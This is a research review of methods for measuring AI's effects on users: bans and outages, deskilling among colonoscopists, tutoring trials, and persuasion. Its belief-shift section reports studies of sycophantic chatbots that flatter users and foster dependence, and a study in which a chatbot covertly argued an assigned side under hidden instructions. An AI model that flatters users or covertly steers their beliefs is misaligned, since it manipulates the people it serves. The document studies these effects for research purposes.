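The ban came too early and was too short to be a good test of slow harms. ChatGPT was four months old, so nobody had used it for years, and four weeks is a short time for depression to lift or a lost skill to return. *Beyond Code* found that developers took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages during the ban, though the evidence for this was weak. This suggests that ChatGPT helped people try new languages, but they may have had the chatbot write the code, so the finding doesn't show how much they learned.

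### Outages

Service outages happen far more often than bans, and no government or user decides when they start. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a public registry of 5,868 AI outages at 30 providers since January 2025. Wu used it to study automated trading on Ethereum, a public ledger that records both new trading programs and their trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing new programs fell to 67 percent of its usual level, and it rebounded three days later. Programs already running mostly traded as before.

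The ledger doesn't record who uses AI, and most outage studies have trouble because they lack this information. If nothing changes during an outage, people may be coping well without AI or may not have been using it. In Wu's study, the drop in new programs makes it likely that many of these traders relied on AI to write code. The same traders released other kinds of program at the normal rate, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation.

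Outages can also test for deskilling, because people suddenly have to work unaided. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. During outages, agents who had been using it still outperformed those who had never had it, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. This is good evidence against deskilling in that job over that period. The assistant suggested answers based on what the best agents said, and people can remember those, but a tool that does the whole task may teach its users less.

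A worker who loses an AI tool halfway through a task may do worse than one who had planned to work without it. A poor result during an outage could therefore reflect the interruption rather than a loss of skill.

An outage usually hits all of a service's users at once, so researchers compare those users with themselves at other times or with users of rival services. The other times have to match the outage in hour and weekday, since services may be more likely to fail when demand is high. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports 51 major disruption days across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, and links the rise to heavier workloads. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so users of the other three apps could serve as a comparison group, as long as not too many Claude users switched to those apps for the day.

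Outages affect what people do. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 percent below average during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023, according to Singapore Management University, where the researchers worked. But researchers can't learn much about depression or gradual changes in belief from an outage of a few hours. Evidence of long-term effects would have to come from events that remove a product for months.

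### Grief for a withdrawn model

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025 and cut off most users' access to the old one. After protests, it brought GPT-4o back as an option, and it later scheduled the model's final removal for 13 February 2026. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts about the change from 381 accounts. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that users mourned the model as they would a dead friend.

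The posts protesting GPT-4o's withdrawal show that some people were strongly attached to it. They came from people who cared enough to protest, so they don't show how common such attachment was. They also don't show that using the model harmed anyone, since people grieve for pets that were good for them too.

Researchers would have to follow users for much longer to learn whether the model had been harmful. Suppose users rate their well-being at 6.0 out of 10 while they have the model, 5.5 a week after losing it and 6.3 six months later, while a comparison group stays at 6.0 throughout. The initial drop would make the model look beneficial, but the later rise above 6.0 would suggest that it had been lowering users' well-being. If their well-being only returned to 6.0, the model might have done no harm, or the harm might have continued after they lost access.

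Finding a comparison group is hard here too. The change reached most ChatGPT users at the same time, so the obvious candidates are users of other chatbots or ChatGPT users who had rarely talked to GPT-4o about personal matters. Both groups probably differ from the people who were most attached to GPT-4o. Those people were also the most likely to return to it once they could, so the August change may have altered their exposure least. Because users moved from one model to another, a study could estimate only how GPT-4o's effects differed from its replacement's, not the effect of using a chatbot.

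*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to give up AI for four working days. They were frustrated, put off tasks and underestimated how long work would take. They also said they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it. One called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", but the study didn't test anyone's skills and had no comparison group. Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption mainly as a sign that people had organised their work around AI, which is different from having lost the ability to do it.

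### Age limits and state laws

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. This could be very useful to researchers because it removed a companion chatbot from the age group that causes the most concern, and for far longer than four weeks. They could compare changes in mood among 16- and 17-year-old users with changes among users aged 18 and 19, who kept their access.

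Several things could weaken this comparison. Some teenagers will have lied about their age or moved to another companion app. Others turned 18 a few months later and regained access. The older group is also at the age when many people leave school and home, which could affect their mood in ways the younger group doesn't share. In Australia, a ban on social media accounts for under-16s began about two weeks later, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the two restrictions there.

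A general survey of teenagers would probably include too few affected users to detect the ban's effect. Suppose that 5 percent of 17-year-olds used Character.AI and half of those switched to a similar app. The ban would then reduce companion use by only 2.5 percentage points, and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on those who stopped would shift the average by 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting that shift would take about 630,000 people per group, even in a simple comparison. Researchers would do much better recruiting known users or linking the company's records to later surveys.

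Laws that apply in only some US states offer another comparison. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Researchers could compare Californian teenagers with those in states that have no such law. But if a company changes its product nationwide because that is easier, teenagers in the other states get the same reminders and can't serve as a comparison group. And if the reminders barely change how long teenagers chat, finding no effect on their mood would not show whether chatting harms them.

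States may also pass such laws because their teenagers' mental health is getting worse. In that case, trends in those states were not parallel to begin with, and a law that helped could look useless. But the start dates of laws are usually known months ahead, so researchers can measure use and mental health before anything changes, which they could not do when Italy blocked ChatGPT overnight. These measurements have to come well before the start date because companies may change their products early.

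## Testing whether AI use erodes skill

The South Korean developer who said he couldn't catch a bug may have lost a skill, or he may never have had it. He may also just have got out of the habit of looking carefully. These are separate claims about what AI does to people, and each needs its own comparison:

- **Deskilling**, when someone loses a skill. Researchers need to compare people's performance without AI before and after they started using it. They also need to know how similar people who never used it changed over the same period.
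- **Failure to learn**, when a beginner never acquires an ability because AI did the practice. There is no earlier skill to measure, so the comparison is with beginners who practised without AI.
- **Reliance**, when people do worse without the tool only while they are using it regularly. This would show up as a quick recovery once they gave it up.

All three require a measure of what people can do unaided. Finished work is a poor measure because it includes the tool's contribution. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams, where they could not. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the same students might have had a similar gap without AI, and the gap does not by itself show that they failed to learn.

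Online records have a related problem. Nobody supervises contests on Codeforces, a programming contest site, so a user's rating can go up because they are using a better AI model. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that may reflect reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who also appeared on the rosters of elite contests.

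### A drop in detection at four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen.

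Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The tool was on some days and off others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

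The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, and each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies. They found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per patient before and after (0.062 and 0.063). These adenomas matter most for cancer, but they are too rare for a study of this size to measure precisely.

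The trial randomised which days had AI, but not whether a patient came before or after the tool arrived. The two groups of patients differed. Those who came later were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Age matters a great deal, since doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. But for age alone to lower the rate by 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by

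$$\frac{6.0}{35.6 - 14.8} \approx 0.29$$

or 29 percentage points, far more than a three-year drop in the median suggests. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

An unrecorded difference between the patients in the two periods is harder to rule out. The ratio of the two detection rates is 1.27, which gives an E-value of about 1.9. To explain the whole gap, a hidden trait would have to be nearly twice as common in one period as in the other and also nearly double the chance of finding an adenoma. Being 60 or over more than doubles that chance, so a trait this strong is conceivable. The researchers did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

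The mix of patients may also have changed because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier, more tired doctors may have found fewer adenomas. However, the count excludes the screening colonoscopies that stopped in January, so the doctors' total workload probably rose by less than the count did. A comparison with Polish clinics that lost their screening patients in the same month but had no AI would help separate the effect of AI from the effects of the suspension.

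Much of the fall came from a few doctors. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men. The men's fall was small enough to be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good few months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

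Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. In a later reply to letters about the study, they describe the fall as happening "once AI was withdrawn". But the centres had not withdrawn it, and the doctors were still using it on other days. The result is therefore better evidence of reliance than of a lost skill.

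If the fall was real, it also affects how to read trials of the tool itself. The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3 percent, which is higher than the 22.4 percent on days without it but lower than the 28.4 percent that doctors achieved before the tool arrived. The same doctors treat both groups of patients, so their experience with AI on some days may affect how they work on others, which is a form of interference. A trial that compares only days with and without AI could then overstate the tool's benefit.

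### Attempts to repeat the finding

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before AI, with AI, and after its removal, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed doctors at one centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. It included 53 doctors, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

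| | AI use when doctors worked unaided | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 doctors | Still in use on other days | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Removed | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | Removed | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
| Japan, 53 doctors | Still in use in other rooms | No decline over three years |

Neither of the Norwegian changes was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would make it reliance. But the Japanese doctors also worked at a centre where AI remained in use, and their unaided detection did not decline, so reliance can't be the whole explanation.

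The Norwegian study can't rule out a loss among experienced doctors nearly as large as the one in Poland, although it used a different measure. The confidence interval for their odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors had another year or more of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

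The Japanese study has the same problem with time, since doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also wrongly states that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors. The Polish study included only experienced doctors.

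Together, these studies make a large and general loss of skill among colonoscopists unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one. They also provide little evidence about doctors who train with AI from the start.

### Trials in schools and universities

Failure to learn is easier to study because a course lasts only a few months and ends with a test. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one of the best-known experiments, in high school mathematics. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues cite it among studies in which general-purpose AI helped students while they had it but left them worse at working alone afterwards. Tutoring software with safeguards may reduce this effect.

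Liu and colleagues' own trial, published in October 2026, involved 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 15 instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their courses and the other 15 did not. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual level. Students with access also participated 0.90 standard deviations less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Grades fell more than twice as much among students whose parents had not been to university as among the others.

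However, Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 percent of students with access to the assistant ever tried it, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, the effect on them would be the average effect divided by 0.15, or roughly 2 to 2.5 standard deviations. That would move an average student to about the bottom 3 percent of the class or lower, which is hard to believe.

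The assistant could have affected other students indirectly, for example if they took its arrival as permission to use ChatGPT. With so few instructors, chance differences in their teaching or grading could also have contributed. Final grades are also an imperfect measure of unaided skill because they can include homework and participation, so students who hand in fewer assignments may get lower grades even if they know as much as before. The trial is a reason to test such tools before giving them to everyone, but it is weak evidence that using one makes students learn less.

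By contrast, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found that AI tools raised exam scores by 0.26 standard deviations at the class level, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.51. Instructors of 55 classes with 7,200 students proposed their own uses of AI, such as practice tutors and simulated interviews with company managers. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. They measured learning with supervised exams, mostly on paper, and compared each class with the same instructor's earlier classes.

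The supervised exams make this a better test of unaided skill than the Maryland trial. Li and colleagues excluded ten class-terms because students might have been able to use AI in the exam. They had not planned this exclusion, but it suits their question. The instructors were volunteers who knew whether their class had the AI tools, so some of the gain could reflect extra effort by the instructors.

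Li and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier trials to letting instructors design the tools, and the design probably does matter. Most of their instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. At Maryland, the assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors ended the term with its tutoring mode switched on. But the Li trial was too small to show which designs worked. Bastani is an author of both the mathematics experiment and the Li trial, so the contrast between them is not a dispute between opposing research groups.

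Results from other trials of AI tutors also vary:

- Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested AI help in maths practice software with more than 6,000 middle-school students and gave them a test one week later. The most encouraging results came when students had to master one exercise before moving on, but even these were only marginally significant.
- Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor on the learning site Khan Academy. Students gained about as much as they would have from practice without AI. Almost all of them tried the tutor, but the typical student consulted it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.
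- Harvard (2024) reports that 194 physics students learned more from a tutor their lecturers had designed than from an active class with a human instructor. This was a brief experiment, so it says little about what they would retain.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, attracted wide attention for a different kind of evidence. They recorded people's electrical brain activity while they wrote essays with or without AI and, as Liu and colleagues note, found differences in how engaged the brain was. The sample was small. More importantly, someone who leaves part of an essay to ChatGPT has less to do, so lower brain activity during the task is expected and does not by itself show that they have lost any ability. The subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", but showing accumulation would require repeated tests of how well people write without AI.

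### A study that could settle the question

None of these studies follows skilled people through several years of AI use with a proper comparison group. A study that did would start by testing everyone without AI. It would then give the tool to a random half of them, or introduce it to workplaces in random order until everyone has it. Researchers would repeat the unaided test every few months. At the end, some participants would stop using AI for a while and take the test again.

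The table gives invented results for radiologists, with all scores from tests without AI:

| | At the start | After two years | After three months without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 80 | 82 | 82 |
| Had AI, if the loss lasts | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Had AI, if it was only reliance | 80 | 72 | 82 |

After two years, the effect of AI is (72 − 80) − (82 − 80), or −10 points, in both of the lower rows, which differ only in the recovery period. Testing on the first day without AI and again a week later would also help tell them apart, because a habit may come back within days, while relearning a skill usually takes longer.

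For trainees, the loss has to be calculated differently, by comparing the skill they reach with AI to the skill they would have reached without it. If they score 30 at the start and would reach 75 without AI but only 60 with it, AI has lowered their final score by 15 points, even though they all improved. A study without a comparison group would show only the 30-point gain.

The sample would have to be much larger than in the colonoscopy studies. Detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28 to 25 percent takes about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies per group by the usual formula. That formula treats each colonoscopy as independent, but some doctors find more adenomas than others. If 2 percent of the variation in results comes from differences between doctors, and each does 100 colonoscopies, the number has to be multiplied by

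$$1 + (100 - 1) \times 0.02 = 2.98$$

which makes about 10,100 colonoscopies by 101 doctors in each group. Comparing doctors with their own results at the start would reduce this somewhat.

Some difficulties would remain even with enough people. Professionals may refuse to work without AI for two years, or agree and then use it anyway. Each unaided test is also practice, so frequent testing could protect the skill whose decline researchers are trying to measure. People also concentrate harder in a test than on an ordinary working day. Using records of real work, as the Polish study did, avoids this problem but makes it harder to keep the cases comparable.

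### When a lost skill matters

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilot. In their view, it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing, working badly or misleading.

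A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose that doctors find adenomas in 28 percent of patients before AI, 33 percent with it, and only 22 percent without it after years of use. If the tool is unavailable for a share $p$ of patients, the overall rate is

$$33(1 - p) + 22p$$

This falls below 28 only if $p$ is more than 5/11, or about 45 percent. A tool that fails one day a month would still leave patients better off on average, even with a serious loss of skill. In Poland, though, the detection rate with AI was no higher than the doctors' earlier rate without it, so there would be no gain to offset the loss of skill.

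The average also doesn't show whether many hospitals lose the tool at the same time. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives cyberattacks as an example of how a tool could suddenly become unavailable. An attack could affect many hospitals at once, and there might be no one nearby who still had the skill.

A tool that gives wrong answers may be a bigger problem than one that is unavailable, because the user gets no warning. In another letter on the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors will wait for the AI to mark something instead of searching the bowel themselves, and so miss growths that the AI also misses. Catching such mistakes takes the same skill that may be fading. The argument from calculators is weaker here, because calculators almost never get a correctly entered sum wrong.

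An experienced doctor who has grown careless may recover with practice, but one who never learned to find adenomas without AI has no earlier skill to recover and can't teach the next generation. Both letters recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. If many hospitals did this, researchers would have repeated measurements of unaided skill from thousands of doctors without setting up a trial.

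## Testing whether AI use shifts beliefs

Harmful changes in belief are harder to identify than loss of skill, because beliefs can rarely be marked right or wrong. A doctor who finds fewer growths without AI is doing worse, but if chatbots made voters more supportive of nuclear power, some people would consider the voters harmed and others would consider them better informed. Changes in belief also aren't diagnosed, so hospital records won't contain them. And opinions spread through conversation, so a man who never uses AI may adopt a view that his colleagues got from a chatbot, which makes him a poor comparison for them.

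### What one exposure can do

Some of the first evidence came from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to argue either for or against social media. People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of them said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinions the other way by 0.19 standard deviations.

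Participants were also asked afterwards what they had believed before the task, and the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. People may not notice that their views have changed, so researchers have to record beliefs beforehand instead of asking about them later. Warnings may not prevent the shift. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the assistant was biased, and neither reduced the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

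Conversations can have larger effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Support for election candidates seems harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on similar experiments, reports shifts of about 2 to 3 points out of 100.

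Because the researchers assigned people at random, these experiments are good evidence that AI can change the beliefs people report a few minutes later. They don't show how often this happens when people aren't paid to discuss politics with a chatbot.

### Chatbots that agree with everyone

Outside the laboratory, a chatbot is more likely to agree with the user than to argue. The Transmitter describes a study in *Science* in which 11 models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 percent more often than human respondents did. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants recalled a conflict with another person and discussed it over eight rounds with either a flattering model or a more impartial one. Flattery made people less willing to take responsibility and repair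 the relationship, according to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. It also made them trust the chatbot more.

Flattery is easy to miss because it pushes people in different directions. Suppose half of a chatbot's users rate a policy at 40 out of 100 and the other half at 60. If the chatbot agrees with everyone and moves each person 5 points further from the middle, the average stays at 50 while the gap between the two halves widens from 20 to 30 points. Researchers who compared only averages would find no effect, so they also need to measure how far apart people are and how confident each person has become.

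The choice of comparison matters too. An agreeable chatbot might look harmful next to a challenging one only because a challenge does people good, so *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives, and added a challenging AI in two of its studies. Researchers can also use a task with a right answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with an AI's help. The researchers measured whether people found the rule and how sure they were, to identify those who became more confident without being right.

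### Whether small shifts add up

A shift after one conversation matters little if it has gone by the following week. Suppose that contact with AI moves a person's opinion by $a$ points each week, and that a share $f$ of the accumulated shift fades each week. If $S_t$ is the total shift after $t$ weeks, then

$$S_{t+1} = (1 - f)\,S_t + a$$

If each week adds $a$ points to the shift in belief and a fraction $f$ of the total fades, the shift levels off at $a/f$, where the weekly loss equals the weekly gain. With a weekly gain of 0.1 points and 5 percent fading, that level is 0.1/0.05, or 2 points. If nothing fades, the shift grows without limit.

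| Share that fades each week | After 8 weeks | After 1 year | After 3 years | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 5.2 | 15.6 | No limit |
| 5% | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After eight weeks, the shifts in the first two rows differ by only about 0.1 points, which few studies could detect. After three years, one is nearly eight times the other. To tell them apart sooner, researchers would have to stop the exposure and measure how quickly the shift fades.

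Few experiments have done this for more than a month or two. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2025 experiments again after one month, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. If the effect fades at a constant rate, it loses about 20 percent of its remaining size each week, as in the bottom row.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up. AI was more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers, and 2,782 of the participants were surveyed again 5 to 10 months later. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Over the median follow-up of ten months, these figures imply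 that the AI's effect shrank by only about 4 percent a week.

The two rates come from different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. But they would be consistent if most of a shift fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. That small part would determine the long-term result. If 86 percent of each week's 0.1-point shift soon faded and 14 percent never did, the permanent part would grow by 0.014 points a week, or about 0.7 points a year, while exposure continued. If that 14 percent also faded eventually, the total would level off. No study has followed people long enough to tell whether it does.

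Persistence also seems to depend on what changes:

- In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), AI conversations made people readier to admit that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large 14 days later.
- In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study in three countries, the benefit of a fact-checking chatbot tended to fade within a week.
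- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed people for about two weeks, but had only 47 of them at the end.
- *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), with 1,035 participants, measured beliefs only straight after the conversation.

The model also adds the same amount for every week, but people may tire of an argument they have already heard, or hearing it again may revive a shift that had begun to fade. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) provides the closest laboratory evidence on repetition. Participants judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and each time saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer in 33 percent of cases. This shows that people keep deferring to a biased system, but not that shifts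 in their political or moral views would build up in the same way over months.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Sceptics argue that laboratory experiments overstate AI's influence because they guarantee a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters from three US states. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones, which participants used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

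The hidden instructions shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If the proposal had been on a ballot, the hidden instructions would have moved about 1 percent of votes and the open conversation 21 percent.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to raise it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people assigned to the hidden version never saw it mentioned.

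But rarity explains only a small part of the gap. Among people who saw the chatbot argue its assigned side, the estimated effect was still only about 0.07 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else persuades much less than a sustained argument. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. Elections are a rare subject elsewhere too. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5 percent of US conversations with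 its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

This is strong evidence that a restrained hidden instruction on one subject shifts beliefs little in two months. But part of the tenfold gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks before. Among those who had an opening for one within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect was 0.10 standard deviations. That subgroup was not randomly selected, but the figure is what one would expect if shifts fade quickly.

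The study is a weaker test of whether effects accumulate. The weekly surveys showed no build-up, but participants averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, so there was little to accumulate. A chatbot that flatters its users, or leans the same way on many subjects, could influence people far more often than this one did.

### Vocabulary, converging opinions and lock-in

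Words are easier than opinions to trace to AI, because ChatGPT uses some words unusually often. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences. Words typical of AI, such as "significant", had become more common in the abstracts and the talks.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes, because conference speakers may read from text that AI helped to write. For each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology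 episodes than predicted from its synthetic control. Its use later fell to 15 percent below the prediction, after the word had become known as a sign of AI writing, but "boast" and "meticulous" stayed more common than predicted.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 3 percent had noticed the chatbot's choice of words. Together, the two studies make a convincing case that AI changes how people talk, but people can pick up new words without changing their beliefs.

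Opinions might also become more alike. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), discussion narrowed the distance between the most extreme opinions in each group by 0.56 points when members had prepared with AI, and by 0.45 and 0.37 points in the two comparison conditions. People who had used AI didn't change their opinions more overall, so a study that measured only the size of individual changes would have missed this difference.

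Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that such convergence could become permanent. AI models learn from what people write, then repeat those views to other people, who take them as independent confirmation. Later models learn from people who have become more confident, and the cycle continues. In the researchers' mathematical model, $N-1$ users and one AI all estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI gives each user's view a weight of $\lambda_1$, and users give the AI's view a weight of $\lambda_2$. An error that passes from the users to the AI and back returns multiplied by

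$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If the number of users multiplied by both trust weights is 1 or less, new evidence eventually corrects the error and everyone arrives at the truth. If the product is greater than 1, the error grows faster than evidence can correct it, and the group becomes confident in a false answer (lock-in). With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81. Raising both weights to 0.11 makes it 1.21, so a small increase in trust is enough to cause lock-in.

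Even with millions of users, the product may not exceed 1, because the weights may shrink as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give less weight to the views of a large group. The model also assumes that users never realise they are hearing their own views repeated.

The researchers then simulated 100 people with a language model, and in every run the group's beliefs converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people. *DEBATE* (2025) compared simulated discussions with human ones and found that private opinions converged more than three times as much in the simulations with an unadjusted model.

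Qiu and colleagues also measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users typed, across 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, variety was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. Lock-in is still a hypothesis, because the results are mixed and people may also have started using the chatbot for a narrower range of tasks, which would reduce variety without changing any beliefs.

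### Comparisons when nobody is unexposed

AI users can spread their opinions to non-users, which makes the effect of AI use harder to measure by comparing the two groups. Researchers can address this by choosing at random which towns get an AI service first, then comparing whole towns. They could also vary the share of residents who get it, for example a quarter in some towns and three-quarters in others. If non-users' opinions shifted more in the towns where more residents had the service, that would be direct evidence of spread.

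The drawback is that the study must be large. A simple comparison of individuals would need about 13,600 people per group to detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. If researchers survey 200 people in each town, and differences between towns account for 2 percent of the variation in opinion, they must multiply that number by $1 + 199 \times 0.02$, or about 5, which means roughly 340 towns per group. National news and social media would still carry opinions between towns.

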